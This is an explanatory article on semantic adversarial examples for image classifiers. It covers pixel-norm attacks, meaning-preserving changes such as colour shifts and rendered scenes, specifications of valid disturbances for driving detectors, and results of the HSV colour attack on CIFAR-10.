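# Semantic adversarial examples: fooling image models with colour shifts, rendered scenes and other meaning-preserving changes

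## What a meaning-preserving adversarial example is

A semantic adversarial example is an image that a vision model mislabels after someone alters it without changing what it shows. The alteration can be large. If a red car is turned blue, or the camera moves slightly to the left, people still see a car, but the model returns another label. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the name. Researchers had already spent several years studying a narrower kind of attack, in which the changes are too small for people to notice, and much of the vocabulary and many of the search methods come from that work.

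### The usual problem

A classifier is a function $F$ that takes an image $x$, represented as pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and returns the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given image, to lower a loss $L(x,y)$. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, usually in a direction that increases the loss.

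Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopt a broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018): an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most papers study something narrower. They start from an image that the model gets right and look for the smallest disturbance $\delta$, a list of changes to the pixel values, that flips the label:

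$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x).$$

The bars stand for a norm, a way of turning all those changes into one number. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner describe the three most widely used norms. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many others change by the same amount. A limit on one of these numbers is a pixel-norm bound, usually written $\varepsilon$. Many attacks fix the bound and then search within it for the disturbance that raises the loss most. A targeted attack must make the model return one particular wrong label, such as "yield" for a stop sign.

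The norm is there to stand in for a condition that the formula leaves out, namely that the picture still shows the same thing.

### How the standard attacks search

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of that entry gives the direction in which the value must move for the loss to rise. FGSM throws away everything but the sign and moves every value by the same $\varepsilon$, in a single step:

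$$x^* = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such a crude step works because small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a disturbance that lines up with the weights shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$ without changing any input by more than $\varepsilon$. With 150,000 pixel values and a step of 0.007, the output moves by about 1,050 times the average weight. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to share this weakness. In 2014 an FGSM step of 0.25 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

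Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of disturbances the attacker may use, and $\Pi$ for the operation that brings an image back to the nearest permitted one whenever a step has carried it outside:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

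Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and FGSM is one step of this procedure. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were similar, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better. They used an $L_\infty$ bound for $\mathcal{S}$, but $\mathcal{S}$ does not have to be a pixel-norm bound, and they suggested exploring richer notions of visual similarity in later work.

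The Carlini-Wagner attack goes back to the smallest-disturbance problem and turns the condition on the label into a penalty. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ drops to zero once the attacker's chosen class has the highest logit. A binary search finds a small value of the constant $c$ that still produces a success, and a change of variables keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so that a standard optimiser can do the rest. In 2016 this attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

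FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all need the gradient, so they require white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the labels, sometimes with a cap on the number of queries. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes how such an attacker can still use white-box methods. The attacker trains a substitute classifier, runs a white-box attack on it, and tries the resulting image on the target. If the image doesn't fool the target, the attacker adds it, with the target's label, to the substitute's training data and repeats the process. This can work because an image that fools one model often fools another.

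### Where pixel distance and meaning part

A change that preserves an image's meaning can have a larger $L_2$ distance than one that alters it. A red car might fill 900 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 colour photograph. Repainting it blue could change its red, green and blue values from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Two of the three values then move by 0.7 at each of the 900 pixels, so the $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{900\times 2\times 0.7^2}\approx 29.7$. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Even if all 20 go from fully black to fully white, the $L_2$ distance is only $\sqrt{20}\approx 4.5$.

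| Change | Pixels changed | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ | Label people give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car to blue car | 900 of 1,024 | 29.7 | 0.7 | the same |
| Handwritten 3 to 5 | 20 of 784 | at most 4.5 | at most 1.0 | a different one |

The colour photograph has about four times as many pixel values as the digit, which accounts for only a factor of two in the nearly sevenfold $L_2$ gap.

$L_\infty$ does better here, since it can rank the digit as the larger change. It also does better on an example from MNIST. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found a real 7 and a real 9 only 3.21 apart in $L_2$. An FGSM step of 0.25 moves an MNIST image by as much as 7.0 in $L_2$, and people still read the digit easily. A limit of 0.25 on each pixel value allows this noise, but an $L_2$ limit large enough to allow it would also allow a 7 to become a 9.

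But a limit on pixel changes can still allow an image's meaning to change. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, one of the researchers edited digits by hand, keeping every pixel value within 0.4 of the original, well under the 0.7 of the repainted car. For 88% of these images, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. An automatic attack that altered few pixels, about 26 on average when it worked, led to the same level of agreement on a new label for 55 of 100 images.

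Two images can also look alike when their pixel values are far apart. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet Gilmer and colleagues remark that for most images this shift is a large disturbance in any of these norms. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point with a slight rotation. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes from several earlier studies that closeness in pixel values is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

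Changing the size of the bound does not fix this. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance from an image to the nearest image that people would label differently. Where distance and meaning disagree, some image with the original label lies farther away than $\varepsilon^*$. A bound below $\varepsilon^*$ excludes that image, so a model can give the same answer throughout the bound and still fail on it. A bound above $\varepsilon^*$ includes the image with the new label, so a model that gives the same answer throughout the bound is wrong about that image.

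Pixel-norm bounds remain useful because a small enough bound guarantees that nobody can tell the two images apart, and it takes one line of code to check. Researchers still study attacks under these bounds. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, deals with the norm that adds up the absolute changes. But the bound covers only a small part of what people would accept as the same picture.

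### Human vision as the constraint

Hosseini and Poovendran put the missing condition into the problem and took the norm out. Writing $\Omega$ for human vision, they ask for an image $x^*$ such that

$$\Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*)\neq F(x).$$

A meaning-preserving adversarial example is an altered image that people label the same as the original but the model labels differently. $\Omega$ is an example of an oracle, the source of the correct label. A change is meaning-preserving if people's label stays the same, however many pixels it alters.

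The formula works only if the model labels the original image correctly. If the model mislabels the original, a colour change that corrects the label meets both conditions. Hosseini and Poovendran also want to count an ordinary misclassified photograph as an adversarial example with zero disturbance, but the second condition excludes it because the label of an unchanged image stays the same. Replacing that condition with $F(x^*)\neq\Omega(x^*)$, which requires the model's label for the new image to differ from the one people give it, fixes both problems.

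Real attackers have reason to prefer this looser rule. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will put up with odd cropping or a border around the picture as long as they can follow the fight. In 2018 the researchers looked for a real system that an attacker could only fool with an undetectable change, and found no convincing example.

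Without a pixel-norm bound, however, there is no guarantee about how the result looks, and *SCOOTER* (Fazlija et al., 2025) concludes that people have to inspect the images. People can notice that an image has been altered without changing the label they would give it, as with a picture of a dog that has been turned green.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can write $\Omega$ down as a formula, so it has no gradient for FGSM or PGD to follow. A search can query people instead, and *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* reports a procedure that does this and converges after a few rounds, but a search that tries a thousand versions of each image cannot ask about every one. Researchers are also unlikely to find a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard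 as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it and one labelled example of each class could label every new image correctly by finding its nearest example.

So methods that have to run automatically replace $\Omega$ with something a computer can evaluate. Hosseini and Poovendran allow only a shift in hue and saturation across the whole image, reasoning that people name objects by shape more than by colour. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) allows a small change to a semantic feature vector, a list of numbers for properties such as pose, lighting and camera position, which a renderer turns into an image. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses a network that also runs backwards to split an image's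 information into the class scores and the nuisance content, which is whatever the network leaves out of its decision.

Each substitute can mispredict how people will label an image. For example, many people will call a lemon a lime if it is turned green. The split that Jacobsen and colleagues make matches people's judgement even less well, because their network's class scores don't depend on most of what people use to recognise an object. They could replace the visible object without changing the scores at all. They also use "semantic" differently from Hosseini and Poovendran. Jacobsen and colleagues call a disturbance "semantic" when it changes the oracle's label, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran's semantic adversarial examples are images whose label stays the same for people. The term "meaning-preserving disturbance" avoids this confusion.

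Because the substitute is only a stand-in, the work follows a natural order. Anyone generating these images, or judging a claim based on them, first decides which changes are valid for the task, then searches among them for one that makes the model err. People then check whether the original label still fits the resulting images. The next step is to ask whether the error matters to the system around the model, since a car that mislabels a distant vehicle may still keep a safe distance from it. The last step is to repair the model, usually by retraining it with the failures included.

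## Deciding which disturbances count as valid

A valid disturbance must preserve the image's label, but that alone is not enough. People would still call a car a car if it hung upside down from a bridge, but a carmaker has little reason to look for failures in such scenes. Dreossi and colleagues argue that the application should determine which disturbances a search covers and which errors count as failures.

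### The argument from the surrounding system

A classifier usually works inside a larger system. In automatic emergency braking, a neural network labels what is ahead in camera images, and a controller uses the label to decide whether to brake. A wrong label can affect whether the car hits something only through the controller, and sometimes it makes no difference. In simulated scenes, Dreossi and colleagues found that one network mislabelled both a car too distant to be a hazard and a nearby car slightly on the wrong side of the road. Only the second mistake could bring the vehicles dangerously close. An attack that only counts wrong labels scores the two equally, so a search guided by that count may find harmless mistakes and miss the dangerous ones.

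They make four proposals. The first is to search a semantic modification space, a set of changes that could plausibly arise in the application. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ values, nearly all of them noise that no camera will record. Their search varied only the other car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness of the picture. The second proposal is that engineers write down what the whole system must do and look for errors that break that requirement. The third is semantic retraining, which uses the requirement and the failures found to steer the model away from harmful behaviour as well as wrong labels. The fourth is that the network pass its confidence to the rest of the system along with the label, and analysts can start with the mistakes it made most confidently.

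A team can adopt some of these ideas without the others. Jain and colleagues, for example, search over scenes and retrain on the failures, but they count every wrong label as a failure and leave the control loop to later work.

Dreossi and colleagues present this as a matter of priorities, and say that arbitrary modifications are still worth considering for security. This makes their claim easier to defend, but it also means that a model can pass a semantic search and still be fooled by an attack the search left out.

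The argument also applies only when the network is part of a larger system. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) describes, among other uses of a network, a program that decides which loan applications to approve. There the network is the whole system, so a wrong decision is a system failure and the argument gives no reason to discount it.

### Which scenes can occur and which errors matter

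It is easy to run together a constraint on inputs, which describes the scenes that can occur, and a constraint on outcomes, which describes the errors that break a requirement. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, keep them apart. Their attacker starts from an input $x$ and must find an $x^*$ that meets three conditions:

$$x^*\in\tilde X,\qquad D(\mu(x,x^*),\alpha),\qquad A(x,x^*,\beta).$$

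Here $\tilde X$ is the set of admissible inputs, and $D$ uses $\alpha$ to limit the distance $\mu$ between the two inputs. $A$ describes the behaviour the attacker wants, and $\beta$ sets how much the behaviour must change. In a standard pixel attack, $\tilde X$ contains every image with legal pixel values, $D$ is a pixel-norm bound, and $A$ is a wrong label. In a semantic search on a whole system, $\tilde X$ contains only images that a renderer can make from a scene, and $A$ requires the system to violate its specification.

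The input and outcome conditions change for different reasons. If a manufacturer starts selling a car in Norway as well as Arizona, the car will meet new scenes and the team has to revise $\tilde X$. If the manufacturer fits weaker brakes, the scenes stay the same but more errors become dangerous, so the team has to revise $A$. A team that drops distant cars from the inputs because missing them is harmless will have to remember to put them back when the brakes change.

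Engineers working on automated vehicles have mostly specified the inputs. They write an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a vehicle should work, such as road layout, traffic signs, weather and the kinds of moving objects nearby. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) points out that these descriptions generally do not define what the vehicle must be able to do in those conditions.

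Formal verification tries to prove that a program meets a requirement for every permitted input, so it needs both a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair $(\Phi,\Psi)$, which a network satisfies if the output condition $\Psi$ holds for every input that satisfies $\Phi$. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance controller for aircraft. If another aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Engineers could write the input condition as intervals on five measurements because those measurements are distances, angles and speeds. With a camera, the inputs are pixel values, and intervals on pixel values cannot express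 "directly ahead".

Seshia and colleagues have worked backwards from a system requirement to the inputs where a classifier error might cause a violation. They treat the result as guidance on where to search. It doesn't specify how the network should behave, because it identifies scenes where a mistake would be dangerous without defining the right answer for them.

### Similar scenes, similar outputs

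Jain and colleagues state a requirement on the model itself, which they call semantic robustness. Let $\theta$ be the semantic feature vector of a starting scene, $\Theta$ the set of all such vectors, and $R$ the renderer that turns a vector into an image. Then

$$\forall\theta'\in\Theta:\quad \theta\approx_\Theta\theta'\ \Rightarrow\ F(R(\theta))\approx F(R(\theta')).$$

Any scene close to the starting scene must give an output close to the original output. In practice, a scene $\theta'$ counts as close to the starting scene $\theta$ if it lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it under some norm. Outputs count as close if they are equal or lie within a stated distance of each other. A semantic counterexample is a nearby scene whose output is not close to the original output.

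The condition only compares the model's answers with each other. A detector that reports a car in every image always satisfies it, so the condition needs a separate requirement that the answer on the original image be correct.

A further problem arises if the condition has to hold for every pair of scenes, as in the version that Seshia and colleagues published earlier. Suppose outputs must be identical and a car moves out of the camera's view ten centimetres at a time. Each scene is close to the one before, so the detector has to keep giving the same answer, and it ends up reporting a car on an empty road. Fixing one starting scene avoids this, but then the condition covers only that scene's neighbours. Seshia and colleagues also describe semantic invariance, which divides the inputs into groups and requires one output within each group. The output can then change from one group to the next,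 but for most images only people can decide where the boundaries between groups should be.

A test also should not require a detector that draws a box around each car to give the same output after a car moves, since the correct box moves with it. Jain and colleagues kept their changes small enough that the original boxes still worked as correct answers. For larger movements, the test has to compute a new correct box for each scene.

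### A valid set for a car detector

Suppose a detector has to find the car in front on a straight road in daylight. The starting scene shows a red car 20 metres ahead, in the middle of its lane and pointing straight along it. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the car is 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long. A designer might allow the following:

- each of the red, green and blue values of the paint lies between 0.05 and 0.95;
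- the distance $z$ lies between 5 and 60 metres;
- the angle $\varphi$ between the car and the lane lies between −0.2 and 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees either way;
- the whole car stays inside its lane.

The last rule links two features. A car that points straight ahead can move 0.85 metres to either side before it touches a line. A turned car takes up more width, so its sideways offset $s$ has to satisfy

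$$|s|+0.9\cos\varphi+2.25\sin|\varphi|\le 1.75.$$

At 0.2 radians this leaves only 0.42 metres. Separate ranges for each feature would therefore allow scenes that break the rule, so a search has to check the features together. Jain and colleagues similarly assume that their procedure keeps each scene within a feasible set, so that a car doesn't leave the road.

These rules cover only the inputs. To judge the outcome, the designer might require the detector to draw a box that overlaps the car's correct box by at least half, and then ask separately which misses would cause a crash.

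If a single norm on the feature vector replaced the list, the ranking of changes would depend on which units the designer picked, because the features have different units. The table compares three changes to the starting scene. For each one, we divide the change in every feature by the width of that feature's permitted range, and the fourth column gives the largest result.

| Change | $L_2$ in metres and radians | $L_2$ in centimetres and degrees | Largest share of a permitted range | Valid? |
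|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaint from red to blue | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | yes |
| Move 1 metre further ahead | 1.00 | 100 | 0.02 | yes |
| Turn by 1 radian | 1.00 | 57.3 | 2.50 | no |

In metres and radians, the three changes are almost the same size, although one of them turns the car across the lane. In centimetres and degrees, moving the car back by a metre becomes the largest change. Dividing each change by the designer's range for it gives a sensible order, but that order comes mostly from the chosen ranges, and the norm adds very little.

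Jain and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the semantic space is not homogeneous, that it is unclear whether one function can measure distance in it, and that a suitable norm should also approximate human perception. For road scenes, they used a separate step size for each feature, from 0.01 for a car's position and rotation to 0.25 for the weather, and three people independently inspected the images to settle the values. For single objects, one attack bounded pose changes at 1.0 when it targeted the network VGG-16 and at 3.0 when it targeted ResNet-50. If these bounds are in radians, like the paper's other pose ranges, they are about 57 and 172 degrees. Which scenes should share a label ought not to depend on the network being tested, so the bound looks more like a setting of the attack than a definition of validity.

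Weather is also difficult because there may be no meaningful value between "fog" and "snow". Jain and colleagues note that addition in $\theta+\pi$, where $\pi$ is the change to the scene, becomes more complicated for weather and backgrounds. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same problem in verification. Engineers encode "yes" and "no" as 0 and 1, then have the verifier search all the values in between because this takes less computation. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither "yes" nor "no".

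### Attackers who ignore the list

An attacker has no reason to stay inside a set that the designer wrote. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim to improve security to state a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, what the attacker can do, and whether attacker or defender moves first. They sort attackers' options into five kinds:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
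|---|---|
| A changed input that nobody can tell from the original | no convincing case as of 2018 |
| Any change that keeps the content | an illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks like a genuine input | a disguised face that must get past a camera and security guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | spam, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | a face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

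Meaning-preserving disturbances belong in the second row, and a designer's list covers only some of them. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much a narrower list can miss, using the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, then the best defence on MNIST against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. They altered only background pixels some way from the digit. Every digit stayed readable, but the defence had 0% robustness to the attack. They also drew a straight line at a random angle across each image, without knowledge of the model, and typically needed six tries to cause an error. A list of poses, colours and lighting conditions would include neither attack.

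Gilmer and colleagues' discussion of stop signs gives some support to the system-level view, though. Researchers often justify studying small disturbances by imagining an attacker who subtly alters a sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could just knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing one however well its classifier works. The researchers add that defenders can sometimes change the system instead of the classifier, for example by having a voice assistant notify its owner whenever it receives a command.

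They also describe a test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered images until one fails. Many defences against small disturbances make this attack easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary images. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagrees with the others about what this implies, and the paper prints his view separately. He argues that a benchmark's test set may not resemble the conditions of use, and that an attacker cares about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. FGSM's errors occupy no volume in the space of images, yet an attacker can find one almost every time. He would weight errors on ordinary images and errors under attack by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was worth using only if attackers would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

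It makes sense to weigh scenes the same way. A valid set defines which scenes can occur, but not how often. A failure that needs a rare combination of colour, angle and distance matters little in everyday driving, but a lot if somebody can park a car that way on purpose.

For security, searching a designer's list of disturbances can show that a model is weak but not that it is safe. Dreossi and colleagues would presumably agree, given what they say about priorities. As a partial remedy, Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of content-preserving changes, keeping some out of training, and testing on those. People still have to judge which families to include, because some of the best available measures of similarity are neural networks with the same weaknesses the test is supposed to measure.

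### Hazards missing from the list

Even with no attacker, the designer may overlook important cases. A search restricted to the valid set above would have missed the dangerous mistake that Dreossi and colleagues found, because that set keeps every car in its own lane and the mistake involved a car slightly on the wrong side of the road. Similarly, the road images that Jain and colleagues used contained cars and buses but no pedestrians, so no search over them could reveal that a model misses pedestrians.

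*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reports such omissions in simulated tests of a pedestrian detector. Varying the pedestrian's size showed that the detector failed systematically for children. It also failed with fog set to 50%, and the researchers concluded that the operational design domain had not precisely specified its assumptions about visibility. A test with only adults in clear weather would have missed both problems.

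One response is to list what is forbidden instead of what is allowed. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, which includes only the conditions it names, from a permissive one, which includes everything except the conditions it rules out. Under a permissive definition, a failure isn't excluded just because nobody thought of the hazard. But this helps little with a search, because a renderer can vary only the features for which it has parameters.

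Engineers may be unable to list every valid scene, even if they forget nothing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that engineers mostly use machine learning when they can't specify the operating domain well, because a model can learn from examples instead. The applications where people most want a complete list of valid scenes are therefore the least likely to have one.

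Some researchers try to extend the list. In *SeFaR* (2026), an expert writes a structured set of features, and foundation models (large models trained for general use) add to it during testing. This should catch some omissions, but it can't show when the list is complete. The specification in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead includes a generative model that has learned real variation from data. The resulting proof covers only the variation that this model reproduces, and the work acknowledges that the guarantee depends on how good the model is.

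### "Detect every pedestrian"

It is also hard to define what the network should recognise. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a formal rule that defines a pedestrian by legs, a torso, arms and a head, but each of those is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian is. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which would leave out someone in a wheelchair. The paper recommends treating the dataset as part of the specification and holding it to the same standards of correctness and completeness. Any group of people missing from the data would then be missing from the requirement too.

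Seshia and colleagues accept that a formal specification of human-like perception is "very hard, if not impossible" to write, so they specify the system instead, requiring a moving vehicle to stay more than some minimum distance from every object. This requirement avoids defining what a pedestrian looks like, and it is the best reply to the objection. But checking it still requires knowing where the objects are. A simulator has their true positions, while on a real road the positions come from sensors and perception software, which may include the network under test.

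*CAMUS* (2019) builds on this advantage of simulators. A program that could read the number and positions of pedestrians from any image without mistakes would already solve the network's task. *CAMUS* therefore includes the simulator in the property to be proved, and defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws when its parameters specify one. This definition is precise, but it covers only the pedestrians the simulator can draw. A proof also needs a formal description of at least part of the simulator, which *CAMUS* leaves for later work.

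A second network can also supply the concept. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example in which one network recognises stop signs and a rule specifies what the driving network must do whenever the first network detects one. Regulators might publish such recognition networks as a reference. If the reference network misses a sign, though, the rule doesn't apply, and the driving network can fail to respond to it and still pass the check.

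*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that formal verification of learned models, too, still concentrates on local robustness, the requirement that small changes to one input leave the output unchanged. It calls for more expressive specification languages. Cordeiro and colleagues report that even local robustness, which can be defined in one line of mathematics, takes a couple of thousand lines to write in the standard format for an image dataset.

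In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues still call it an open challenge to write formal specifications for systems that act on learned representations. They describe a concept by example. An engineer supplies reference pictures, and a pretrained network turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The concept applies to a new picture if its embedding is close enough to that of a reference picture. In one robot task, the concept "object not grasped" had a distance threshold of 0.409. Over four consecutive frames, the distance rose from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the last frame showed the gripper holding the object. With a threshold of 0.43, the monitor would have missed the grasp in that frame. Kapoor and colleagues set such thresholds from held-out data, and they warn that closeness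 between embeddings may not match the distinction an engineer has in mind.

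## Generating examples by shifting colours

Changing colours is the simplest way to look for semantic adversarial examples. It takes only a photograph and some arithmetic on its pixels, without a renderer or a description of the scene. It is harder to decide how far the colours can shift before people would label the image differently.

### Two numbers for the whole picture

Image files usually store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). Hosseini and Poovendran convert these into hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, from red at 0 through green at 1/3 and blue at 2/3 back to red at 1. Value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. Saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers, divided by the largest, so it is 0 for grey and 1 for the most vivid colours.

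The attack picks a hue shift $\delta_H$ and a saturation shift $\delta_S$ and applies them to every pixel:

$$x_H^*=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x_S^*=\mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x_V^*=x_V.$$

Hue is a position on the colour wheel, so it wraps round, while saturation stops at 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel's hue and saturation by the same two amounts keeps the picture smooth. A separate random colour for each pixel would look like noise.

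The search for the two numbers is random:

1. Convert the image to HSV and set the trial counter $i$ to 0.
2. Draw $\delta_H$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Draw $\delta_S$ uniformly between $-i/N$ and $i/N$, where $N$ is the maximum number of trials, 1,000 in the experiments.
4. Shift every pixel, convert the result back to RGB and ask the model for a label.
5. If the label differs from the one for the original image, return the new image and stop. Otherwise add 1 to $i$ and go back to step 2, giving up after $N$ trials.

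The first trial therefore changes only the hue, the 101st can shift saturation by up to 0.1, and the last can shift it by almost the full range. Hosseini and Poovendran widen the range slowly because a large saturation shift makes a picture nearly grey or garish. Formally, they want the smallest $|\delta_S|$ that fools the model, but the search only approximates this because it returns the first success. The search uses no gradients, so it needs only black-box access to the model.

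The shape bias they appeal to is a finding from psychology about how people name new objects, so it applies less to familiar things that people recognise partly by colour. The experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes such as ship, truck, frog and horse. The shape bias does suit this dataset, because none of the classes depends on a particular colour.

Hosseini and Poovendran also cited evidence that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, share people's bias towards shape. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) later cited a series of studies in which such networks instead relied more on local texture than on overall shape. If those studies are right, people and networks use different cues to recognise objects, and an attack that preserves outlines can fool a network without fooling a person.

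### What happens to one pixel

A red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has a hue of 0, a saturation of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and a value of 0.8. Adding one third to the hue gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), a green with the same saturation and value.

It does not look equally bright, though. Green light looks brighter than the same amount of red or blue, so the television standard Rec. 709 defines luminance, a measure of visible brightness, as $0.2126R+0.7152G+0.0722B$. If we treat the pixel values as proportional to the amount of light, luminance rises from about 0.33 to 0.63. Pixel values in ordinary image files are not proportional to light, and correcting for that makes the increase nearly threefold.

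This matters because Hosseini and Poovendran treat value as the part of the image that holds the object's structure. Suppose the red pixel belongs to a ball on a lawn of colour (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). The ball is darker than the grass, with a luminance of 0.33 compared with 0.63. The shift turns the ball green, with luminance 0.63, and the grass blue, with luminance 0.24. The outline remains, but the ball is now brighter than the grass. In other images, a shift could make the luminance contrast between object and background very weak.

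A hue shift alone does not change grey pixels, because a pixel with no saturation has no hue. But grey pixels become coloured if the attack also raises saturation. Software usually records their hue as 0, so adding one third to the hue and 0.4 to the saturation turns a mid-grey pixel of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into a green one of (0.3, 0.5, 0.3). Every road, cloud and white wall in the picture takes on the same green tint.

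Multiplying saturation avoids the tint because a grey pixel's saturation stays at zero. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this version in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, but they replace the random trials with a form of PGD that adjusts the shift instead of thousands of pixel values. PGD needs white-box access, and random trials already cover most of the possibilities because there are only two numbers to choose.

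### Results on CIFAR-10

The network VGG16 labelled 93.6% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 5.7% after the attack. The attack tried up to 1,000 recoloured versions of each image and succeeded if any of them fooled the model, so the 5.7% applies to an attacker who can keep trying. A single random hue shift fooled the model on just over 14% of images, which is closer to the effect of a chance recolouring.

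In a targeted version of the attack, Hosseini and Poovendran got the model to give the wrong label they had chosen 35.4% of the time. Each image has nine wrong labels, so an attacker could produce about three of them on average by changing two numbers.

They also attacked the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD to withstand small pixel changes. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4% according to the table of results (the introduction gives 8.6%). The model probably failed because its training included no changes this large. Such training on CIFAR-10 usually limits the change to each pixel value to 8/255, or about 0.03, while the red pixel above changed by 0.6 in two of its three values, 19 times the limit.

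A later experiment in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) supports this explanation. It tested much smaller colour changes, of at most 0.1 per RGB value. An undefended ResNet-32 was only 5.9% accurate on the altered images, but the same network trained against pixel changes of 8/255 was 74.9% accurate. So pixel training protects against colour shifts somewhat beyond its own bound, but not against shifts large enough to turn a red car green.

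Defending a network against pixel attacks can make it slightly more vulnerable to colour shifts. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, ran the HSV attack on a CIFAR-10 network before and after training it on pixel attacks with a modified loss. The HSV attack's success rate rose from 86.7% to 96.6%, while that of a pixel attack closely related to PGD fell from 96.9% to 50.0%.

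### Finer control over the colours

The HSV attack can produce green skies and purple grass, as Laidlaw and Feizi complain. It also adjusts only two numbers, which gives it little control over which wrong label the model outputs. Later methods allow many more changes but restrict where or how far colours may shift.

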